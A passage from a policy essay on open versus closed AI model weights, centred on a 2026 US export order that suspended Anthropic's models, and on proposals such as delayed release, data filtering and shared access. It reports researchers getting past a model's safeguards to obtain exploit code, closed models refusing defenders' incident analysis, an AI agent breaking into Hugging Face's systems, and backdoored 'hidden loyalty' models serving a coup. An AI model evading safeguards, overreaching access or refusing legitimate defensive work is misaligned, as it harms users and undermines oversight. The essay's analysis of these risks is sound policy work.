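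Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify flaws in software despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. After the government heard of this, it sent Anthropic an export control directive on 12 June. Anthropic complained that day that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It turned both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably identify, in real time, the foreign nationals the directive covered.

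Accounts of the motive differ. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, saying that the government had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic did not mention a refusal. The Economist suspected that the administration's real target was Anthropic, with which it had quarrelled before, and that foreign users were harmed incidentally.

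Other reports help show who lost access to which models. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) covers the US National Security Agency (NSA), Herald Corp covers South Korea, and The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* covers the organisations that had been using an older version.

| Who | What happened to their access |
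|---|---|
| The public, in every country | Lost Fable 5 until 1 July |
| Some American organisations | Lost Mythos 5 until the government approved its return on 26 June |
| Parts of the NSA | Lost Mythos 5, but may have kept earlier versions |
| Cisco and Dragos, two security suppliers | Kept Mythos Preview, the version from April |
| Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency | Lost Mythos about ten days after joining the partner programme |
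| The UK's AI Security Institute | Lost access, though its job includes testing such models |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Never got the access Anthropic had offered |

The public therefore went without Fable 5 for 19 days. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing with officials how to extend access to those partners.

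### Did open models fill the gap?

Most people didn't need an open-weight model to replace Fable 5, because Anthropic's other models and its American competitors' models stayed online. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days, so few organisations had built anything on it. Anthropic later found that many weaker models could also identify the flaws that Fable 5 had spotted in Amazon's report. All the models it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Kimi K2.7, whose Chinese developer the order did not cover. If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew a model from hundreds of millions of people while other models still had the ability that had alarmed officials.

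Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, within days of the order. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about the episode, reports, using OpenRouter's data, that Anthropic's share of use fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6 per cent two weeks later, while GLM's rose from zero to 6.7 per cent. The post concludes that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost.

The underlying numbers support a weaker conclusion. Anthropic's weekly total fell by 0.32 trillion tokens, from 5.95 trillion to 5.63 trillion. The post's daily figures imply that the weekly total for GLM models rose by nearly six times as much, from about 0.4 trillion to about 2.3 trillion, so most of GLM's new use must have come from elsewhere. Even after the fall, Anthropic's total was higher than the roughly 4.6 trillion calculated for early June, before Fable 5 came out. GLM-5.2 was also new and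 cost a tenth as much as Fable 5, so it would have attracted users anyway. An analyst quoted in the post called the change "partial routing, not overnight replacement". The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, likewise said it would be a wild overstatement to claim that everyone had switched.

Foreign security teams that lost Mythos 5 were worse off. GLM-5.2 was only about as good at hacking as closed models from before Mythos. GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and Z.ai released its weights about eleven weeks after the order. If the order had stayed in force, South Korea's security agency would have had to wait until then for a comparable tool that Washington could not withdraw, and criminals would have gained access to it at the same time.

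### What governments did next

Ukraine has gone furthest towards relying on models that no foreign company controls. In July a senior ministry official said the country would favour AI systems it can run on its own servers (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, 2026, *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*). A country at war may reasonably prefer an older model to a better one if a foreign government can switch the better one off.

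Other governments mostly talked about building their own models. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects reactions from European politicians, many of whom wanted Europe to develop its own models faster. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) defended open-source AI but also urged France and Europe to do their own frontier research. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). That would have replaced one closed American developer with another, and Washington soon asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners too, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced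 AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Building a frontier model is much harder than downloading one. Nolan cites an estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. According to Res Publica, American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers 35, and European laboratories only a handful. Nine days before the order, the European Commission published a plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, but it had not settled how to pay for it. The plan would require only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts to meet its strong standard of European control. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by The Economist, doubted that a US government that had just refused to share Fable would sell its allies enough chips to train an equivalent.

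Open-weight models avoid most of this expense, since a country needs far fewer chips to run a model than to train one. They also suit a modest definition of sovereignty. According to The Decoder, the German security researcher Thorsten Holz said after the order that a country must be able to keep using critical technology during a conflict, but doesn't have to be self-sufficient. A trailing model can meet that standard for translating documents or answering the public's questions, but might not for defending a power grid.

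The pricing formula from the market also applies to governments. A country that might lose American models should concede at most the extra value of those models over the best it can run itself, plus the cost of switching. Open-weight models reduce that extra value for routine services, which weakens Washington's threat there, but the extra value is still large for the newest cyber defences. European companies don't seem very worried about losing either. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* describes businesses pushing back against the EU's plans because they expect isolation to make them less efficient.

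A government that frees itself from foreign AI may not give its people the same freedom. Russia's new AI law puts the country's own models under state control, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026), and the government now hopes to export this arrangement.

### Rival powers and the American lead

By July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly use. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) suggested that building the smartest models might no longer be enough for American companies to win. But that is about a commercial lead, and a country can lose customers to cheaper models while its army and spies still have the best ones.

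Estimates of the overall American lead vary. In June, The Economist put China about a year behind and thought the American advantage could become impossible to overcome if models learned to improve themselves. Gordon notes that DeepSeek judged its own models three to six months behind.

On either estimate, China's ability to train such models limits the American lead over China more than releasing them does. The Chinese army could use DeepSeek's models even if DeepSeek kept the weights private. Release lets Chinese developers learn from one another, which may help them keep up, but the US military can download the models too, and so can India or Taiwan. Release most helps countries that can't train comparable models and would otherwise have to depend on the United States or China.

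Amodei replies that a state's most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for its army and security services. Something close to this has already happened in the United States. According to Small Wars Journal's summary of a *Financial Times* story (2026), about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA by early June to apply Mythos to intelligence work. It is not known whether the agency has used the model to attack anyone. Anthropic had announced Mythos, so it was not secret, but the public had no open-weight equivalent until the end of August.

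Secrecy also makes such a lead hard to measure. In June, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The Economist printed the remark, but its defence editor later wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood, and that the agency had been using Mythos in an authorised test of internal networks. If a senior senator can get this wrong, a rival government may have trouble judging how far behind it is, and may assume the worst.

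The Economist compares the order with two earlier attempts to control a technology. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a kind of weapon, until campaigners won the right to export most of it. In 1946, Congress ended nuclear cooperation with all foreign countries, including Britain, which had shared its early research during the war. Full cooperation resumed only after Britain showed it could build a bomb.

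Britain first tested an atomic bomb in 1952, seven years after the United States. Its capability trailed badly but still changed how Washington treated it, because one bomb can destroy a city even if the other side has better bombs. This challenges the argument's first premise by suggesting that a trailing capability can deter a leading power if it does enough damage in absolute terms. But Britain kept its bomb to itself, while a public model powerful enough to deter a superpower would also be available to every terrorist group. Such a model could not provide this kind of check without also creating that danger.

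### Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how a safety decision can produce exclusive access. In April 2026 the company judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in some 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200, including the US government.

The case for doing this is strong. Mozilla and other members fixed large numbers of flaws before attackers had a comparable model. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, criminals would have had them before those repairs. Firefox was still vulnerable to a weaker model in October. The public also waited only two months for Fable 5, which Anthropic released with safeguards designed to block dangerous hacking.

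The Next Web argues that a private company should not have as much power as Anthropic does over a tool that matters to national security. The US order covered foreign nationals but apparently did not settle which existing members could keep Mythos Preview, so Anthropic decided case by case and didn't publish its criteria. Cisco and Dragos kept the model, while ENISA was turned away. The Next Web thinks these outcomes reflect the export rule rather than a judgement of merit.

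Anthropic's power turned out to be fragile, though. The company had spread access across companies and governments in many countries, which made misuse by any one of them less likely, but the government undid much of that with one letter. When Mythos 5 first came back, only American organisations got access. This is a mild example of what Forethought fears, which is that a developer restricts a dangerous model for good reasons and a government then narrows access further for reasons of its own.

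Closed weights can also protect people from their government. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to allow some uses of its models. A developer can refuse only while the government needs its permission. If the weights are public, this check on state power disappears, because officials can download the model, remove its refusals and use it however they like. The check is weak even when weights are closed, because another company may agree to what Anthropic refused, and the NSA went on to work with Anthropic anyway.

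### Would a trailing model help to stop a coup?

No one has tried to seize a country with AI, so the evidence here is indirect. Forethought describes several ways it could happen. These need different defences, and a public model months behind the frontier would help against some much more than others.

**Military AI loyal to one person.** Legislators could use a public model to search contracts and technical documents for signs that military robots will obey a president's illegal orders, but only if they can get the documents. A year-old model can easily read them, so the lag hardly matters. Once the robots are in service, a chatbot is little help against them. Opponents could use local models to organise strikes or keep communicating, as Gladstein's activists do, but this would be unlikely to deter someone who no longer needs workers or soldiers to cooperate. They might also try to hack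 the robots, but they would need a model strong enough to break into military systems, and few people would want such a model to be public.

Open weights could even make this route easier. If the companies that supply closed models refuse to build loyal systems, a ruler could fine-tune an open-weight model instead, and a model six months behind might be good enough to use against unarmed people.

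A developer could give a model a hidden loyalty by training it to behave normally until a signal triggers it to serve a particular person. Open release helps outsiders look for this, because they can examine a model's weights for as long as they like and practise on old models to develop better methods. This advantage doesn't depend on open models being close behind the best closed ones. But the model most likely to help with a coup is a closed one inside the army or a leading developer, and outsiders might never see it.

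If auditors get access to the suspect model, they could use a public model from another developer to help test it, since that model would be less likely to share the hidden loyalty. But random testing might find nothing. If the signal occurs in one in a million prompts, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. A better auditing model would help mainly if it could guess what the signal might be. The prospect of an audit might still deter a plotter who couldn't be sure the loyalty would stay hidden. Open release is also risky, because a developer could hide a loyalty in a model that millions of people then download and nobody can recall.

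**Superior hacking.** This is where the lag matters most. Defenders can use a public model to find and fix flaws before a group with a better private model exploits them, but they have to find nearly all of them. Suppose the public model can find 90 per cent of the flaws that the private one can, and that each flaw is equally likely to be missed. If the private model finds 20 ways into a military network, the chance that defenders using the public model have missed at least one is

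1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

Defenders would have to find about 99 per cent of such flaws to bring the chance below 20 per cent, which is unlikely if they are several months behind. The better private model may also find kinds of flaws that the public one can't recognise.

A trailing model might help more once an attack has begun, for example by searching records for unusual activity. Military networks can also have protections that don't depend on finding every flaw, such as keeping weapons disconnected from other systems. These would make an attacker less confident of success, but they don't require a public model. Deterring the attacker by threatening to hack back would require a public model, which would give the public the offensive ability that makes open release dangerous.

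Glasswing protects against hacking better than a later open release does because it gives defenders the stronger model first. That protection fails if the people who choose the defenders are also planning the coup.

### How much a few cases can prove

A single 19-day suspension can't show how governments and companies would react to a year-long one, or whether open-weight models affected Washington's decision to lift the controls. GLM-5.2 had become popular during the suspension, and American commentators were warning that China would benefit. But Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, which the company presents as the solution. Either could have been enough to persuade officials, who have not explained how they weighed them.

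Gladstein trains activists and wants open release to continue, so he is less likely to mention activists who were caught because their tools failed, or police officers who found the same models useful. Even a complete list of both kinds of case would not show how the protests would have gone without AI.

It is harder to tell whether open-weight models deter coups, because a deterred coup might leave nothing to observe. The absence of any AI-enabled coup so far could equally mean that nobody has tried or that the technology isn't ready. A fairer test would compare how governments treat people and countries that can run a good model of their own with how they treat similar ones that can't, but there are too few cases so far.

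## Proposals that try to keep the check and reduce the danger

In most of the cases described so far, a developer either posted a complete model for everyone or kept it private. Several researchers and companies have proposed options in between. A developer could release a model later, leave dangerous knowledge out of it, or give the strongest version only to several independent bodies. If any of these works, the check on concentrated power no longer has to be strongest when the danger of misuse is greatest.

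### Releasing later and using the delay

Training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year, so a dangerous capability eventually spreads even if its first developer never releases anything. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They distinguish two effects of falling costs, an access effect that brings an existing capability within reach of people with less money, and a performance effect that gives everyone a better model for the same money. Because of the performance effect, the biggest spenders move on to new capabilities while others catch up with the old ones.

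Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls by two-thirds a year. An equally capable model would cost about $333 million after one year, $37 million after three and $4 million after five. A government could perhaps watch everyone able to spend $1 billion on training, but not everyone able to spend $4 million. Pilz and colleagues use a conceptual model whose curves don't come from data, but it gives a reason to expect a warning period, because large developers will usually encounter a dangerous capability before anyone else has it.

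In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She thinks society should use it to build defences instead of trying to permanently stop a capability from spreading. Permanent control would have to become increasingly intrusive as costs fell. She compares it to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

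Toner sketches what defenders should do during the buffer, but claims no expertise in cybersecurity or biology. In cybersecurity, the operators of power grids and other critical systems would have to change their practices, software companies would have to build the best models into defensive tools, and governments would need plans for recovering from a major attack. In biology, preparations include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, preparing to manufacture them quickly, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks. Much of this needs no AI, so it could start before a dangerous model exists. Better forecasts therefore give defenders more time, as later releases do. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

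Whether a delay is long enough depends on who finishes first. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers a developer that gives a model to selected defenders and publishes the weights later. The early access is a real head start only if the defenders have protection in place before the weights come out and before attackers get a comparable model some other way, such as by theft, distillation or a foreign release. If defenders take 1/*μ* years on average, attackers take 1/*λ* years, the two times are random and independent, and the planned delay is *τ* years, the probability of a head start is

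*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

The table applies this formula to the defence delays from the earlier example, treating 3 months for cyber and 24 months for biology as averages.

| Defence and planned delay | Attackers find a substitute in 12 months on average | Attackers find a substitute in 3 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, 6 months | 73% | 49% |
| Cyber, 24 months | 80% | 50% |
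| Biology, 6 months | 18% | 10% |
| Biology, 24 months | 32% | 11% |

Extending the delay from 6 months to 24 achieves almost nothing against the well-resourced attackers in the table if they can find a substitute in 3 months. But an amateur who can't steal a model or get one from abroad has to wait the full delay. That matters most in biology, where much of the worry is about amateurs.

The delay would also have to bind developers in every country. Commey points out that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. China's rules for public AI services give it no power over copies held abroad. Without an agreement, models of a given capability would become openly available as soon as any one developer published one. If the United States imposed a two-year delay and China did not, Americans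 who wanted a recent open model would depend even more on Chinese companies.

Some developers have voluntarily delayed releasing their models' weights. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it in 2019, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. A company that delays longer loses users, so it has little reason to wait unless its rivals do. Amodei writes in Anthropic's July statement that limited cooperation with China against AI-designed biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. For the same reason, China could agree to a shared delay for models with strong biological skills. An agreement covering coding models would be harder to reach because they earn most developers a great deal of money.

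When progress is faster, defenders have less time before somebody else reaches the same capability, and a model held back for a fixed period is further behind when it is released. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, two years is nearly seven doublings, so closed models could by then handle tasks about 100 times as long as the newly released model could. Such a model might still hold down the price of summarising support calls, but it would be useless against a decisive lead. Toner doubts that buffers would suffice if several new threats arrived within a few years, and also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models the public already has much better at hacking. Z.ai's further training of GLM-5.2's base did something close to this.

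Commey mainly objects that withholding a model may delay defenders more than attackers. If a hostile state can get a substitute faster than a small hospital can, restriction leaves the hospital worse off relative to the state. Hugging Face had a similar problem after an OpenAI agent broke into its systems in July. Its staff first asked closed models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because their safeguards treated the attack code as a sign of misuse, so the staff finished the work with GLM 5.2 on their own machines. This is only one incident, and nobody knows how often closed models refuse defenders' requests. But it shows that some defenders need a model they can run themselves, and that a fairly recent open one may be good enough.

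### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Someone who downloads a model can remove its refusals and get the knowledge they withheld, which is still in the weights. Filtering the training data is meant to keep that knowledge out of the weights. Before training begins, the developer runs a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, over the data and discards documents on subjects such as making a virus more dangerous.

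Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried this at Anthropic with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained models from scratch on the filtered data and preserved the useful abilities they tested for. On a test of harmful capabilities, the models' margin over random guessing fell by 33 per cent. For example, if an ordinary model scored 55 per cent on a test where guessing would score 25, the filtered model would score about 45, still well above guessing.

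The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites studies, including *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, in which models trained on filtered data resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models whose developers had added safeguards after training. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks. Some methods meant to make a finished model forget dangerous material only hide it, and researchers have reversed such methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that the *Deep Ignorance* filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents.

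The results are inconsistent, however. OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective when they tried it with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers often don't publish how much they removed. Filtering seems to work better on whole scientific fields than on narrow topics. A developer may also discover a mistake only at the end of an expensive training run. Even a perfect filter can't stop an attacker from giving the model a dangerous paper, and a model with strong general skills may be able to use it.

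AE Studio, a software and research company, has developed a more flexible method with Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called GRAM (Gradient Routed Auxiliary Modules). A model normally spreads what it learns from each document across its weights. GRAM steers what the model learns from dangerous documents into separate modules, which the developer can switch off. A developer could delete the virology module before publishing the weights and keep it in a closed version for vetted scientists. With filtering, the developer would have to train two models to do the same.

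Roland and colleagues found that one model trained this way could replace several models, each trained with a different category of dangerous data removed. Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, says in a company press release that the dangerous knowledge stayed out even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. In July, Amodei cited the work as a promising way to make open models safer.

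The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes the research as preliminary and says Anthropic hasn't applied it to its production models. A larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from what it still knows. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) raises the same doubt about filtering. The company, which makes the open-weight model Inkling, still thinks biology is a good area in which to try filtering, because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific protocols, reagents and experimental results that a model learns from particular documents and can't easily deduce.

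Dangerous cyber skills are much harder to separate from useful ones. As Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains, the knowledge that helps someone patch a vulnerability also helps someone exploit it. An office assistant doesn't need virology, but a programming assistant that doesn't understand how programs mishandle memory will write worse code. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question.

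Hacking skill also comes partly from practice, which filtering documents doesn't prevent. A developer can skip that practice or weaken the skill, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, but others can give the model that practice later. This training doesn't require a laboratory or secret documents, because the model can check whether an exploit works itself.

Filtering and modular training would barely weaken the market check, since few businesses need a model that can explain how to make a virus. They could also shorten the delay needed for a safe release. In the earlier example, removing the biological danger completely would cut the wait from 24 months to 3, which is soon enough for the model to work as a check.

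The main objection is that the developer can keep the complete model. A company or government with the hacking module switched on would have the capability that matters in a coup or a war, and the public's version would lack it. A university abroad that wanted to use the virology module to develop a vaccine would also need the developer's permission. Removing dangerous knowledge therefore protects people from one another better than it protects them from the developer.

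### Sharing the strongest models with several bodies

For capabilities too dangerous to publish, Forethought compares the risk of a coup with the risk that terrorists or foreign enemies get hold of them. The risk of a coup is very high if one person or organisation has sole access. Publishing the capability ends that sole access but also gives the capability to terrorists. Denying everyone access works only if nobody can get around the safeguards, because the first person to do so would have the capability alone. Forethought therefore prefers sharing the capability with several trusted bodies, which could resist anyone attempting a coup while keeping it from the public.

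The appropriate recipients depend on the capability:

- **Military research and weapons.** Few people would have access, but several government bodies would oversee development and use.
- **Hacking.** The people who secure critical systems would get it first. Several parties would monitor them, in case someone quietly exploited flaws instead of fixing them.
- **AI research.** Employees and auditors would both have it, so that a chief executive couldn't build hidden loyalties that nobody else was able to detect.
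- **Political and strategic planning.** Most of this could be public. If not, it would go to auditors, the developer's staff and board, all political parties and foreign governments.

Sharing the strongest model with a chosen group comes closer to checking a decisive lead than delay or filtering, which would give recipients an older or weaker model. It does little to check market power, because a small company outside the group gains nothing and established firms inside it may pull further ahead.

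Forethought describes the kinds of bodies that should have access but leaves much of the choice to developers and governments, which the arrangement is supposed to restrain. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, and the US government later cut off many of the foreign ones. A legislature could write the list of bodies with access into law, so that changing it would require a vote. That would make it harder for one official to remove a critic, though not if the same party controlled the legislature and the government.

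Recipients also need to keep their access after a quarrel with the developer or the state. If they use the model through the developer's service, the developer can cut them off when the check is most needed. It can't do so if they hold the weights and run them on their own computers, but each extra copy is another that a spy could steal. If each recipient had a 1 per cent chance a year of losing its copy, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be about 5 per cent with five recipients and 87 per cent with 200, roughly the number in Glasswing. Only a few bodies could therefore hold a truly dangerous model independently, so a plotter would have only a few to capture or intimidate.

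Forethought suggests contracts that let both developers and governments veto especially dangerous projects, and models that alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. It concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards, but hopes that removing them would be slow and conspicuous enough to discourage an attempt.

Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as one precedent for sharing decisions between countries. In it, the United States and Britain agreed not to use the atomic bomb against others without each other's consent. But the United States still cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and it took a British bomb to restore full cooperation. A partner that can build its own model is in a much stronger position than one that has only been promised access.

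In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a research commons that could provide this kind of independence. Scientists from many institutions could work there at the frontier without joining one of the leading companies. The commons would need enormous computing power, access to the best models, skilled staff, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. Konwinski takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and doesn't call for openness regardless of them.

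A commons that could train its own models could keep publishing them even if today's developers stopped. Its scientists could also test the claims of leading developers. As an example of why outsiders might want this, Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

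Konwinski admits that even a well-funded commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. Scarcity might push it towards better methods, but even a small lag could leave it too late to prevent a decisive lead. Konwinski doesn't propose a way to choose members or decide which results they may publish. If the commons borrowed closed models from companies and computers from one government, the companies or the government could withdraw support. Funding from several countries, with machines in more than one, would make that harder, but it would also make secrets harder to keep. Another strong developer near the frontier would intensify the race, leaving the leading developers less time to be careful.

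### Letting tests decide

All of these proposals require someone to judge when a model is too dangerous to publish. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* to guide that judgement. It sorts models into three zones. Developers can release green models in full, should release yellow models in stages or only to vetted users, and should suspend the release of red models.

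To choose a zone, an assessor considers where people could run the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile fine-tuning and how well society could withstand the harm. Society's resilience is the most useful of these factors for keeping the check while reducing the danger, because it makes the decision depend on defences rather than a fixed number of months. In effect, it adds a test of those defences to the end of Toner's buffer. A model rated red this year could be rated green next year if software companies have changed how they deliver fixes.

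The framework presents GLM-5.3, which security partners tested first, as an example of a staged release. But Firefox was still vulnerable about two months after the weights came out, so a rule that made releases wait for defenders would have delayed this one longer. The framework also recommends only light checks for models well below the frontier. That would be a mistake if "well below" included models like GLM-5.3, which trailed the frontier by six to seven months in cyber but still wasn't harmless.

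The framework leaves uncontrolled deployment off its list of risks, on the ground that no substantial evidence shows open release makes loss of control worse. But nobody can shut down an agent running on public weights, so the evidence the framework requires might arrive only after a serious failure. Z.ai also has a commercial interest in rules that let it keep publishing. The compulsory tests that Amodei wants would cover uncontrolled deployment too.

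In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers open a model only after providing credible evidence that people can manage its risks. The degree of access would depend on what the evidence showed. A later article from their employer, the Centre for Future Generations, *Can open weight models ever be safe*, suggests that only verified users might get the weights of some future models. Brooks, by contrast, would restrict a model only on strong evidence of danger. When tests are inconclusive, as is common in biology, Brooks's rule would therefore allow release, while the rule in *Beyond the Binary* would not.

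Özcan and colleagues also observe that developers have no common standard, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Hosting sites could only partly enforce such a standard, and licence terms are even weaker. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes.

Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. It found no material risk beyond that of existing open models. For stronger models, it proposes to widen access in stages, starting with a monitored service, then allowing customised versions on its own machines, and finally releasing the weights. It has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what should stop the process.

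Comparing Inkling only with existing models does not solve the moving baseline problem. Testing also tends to measure the harms of release but not the benefits. The framework lists the spread of power among the benefits of open weights, but the questions that determine a model's zone are all about harm. An assessor who follows them could keep a model from the public without considering who would then have sole access to it. Reviewers could estimate how far outsiders would be behind the leaders with and without the release.

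The table compares what the proposals could do if governments and developers carried them out well.

| Proposal | Developers' market power | A government's power over its people | A decisive lead | Mass misuse | Uncontrolled deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay release and build defences | Checks prices for routine work | Helps with private, routine work | Little help | Reduces it if defences are ready in time | Little help |
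| Remove dangerous knowledge | Keeps most of the check | Keeps private use | Little help, since leaders keep the full model | Promising for biology, weak for cyber | Little help |
| Share with several bodies | Little help | Helps if courts, legislators or opposition parties keep access | Strongest option if access survives a dispute | Reduces it unless a copy leaks | Reduces it while few hold the weights |
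| Research commons | Some help, if it publishes models | Little direct help | Some help, if it stays near the frontier | Depends on what it publishes | Depends on what it publishes |
| Release rules based on tests | Keeps the check for models that pass | Keeps private use of models that pass | Little help unless tests also cover private models | Reduces it if all capable developers take part | Reduces it only if tests cover it |
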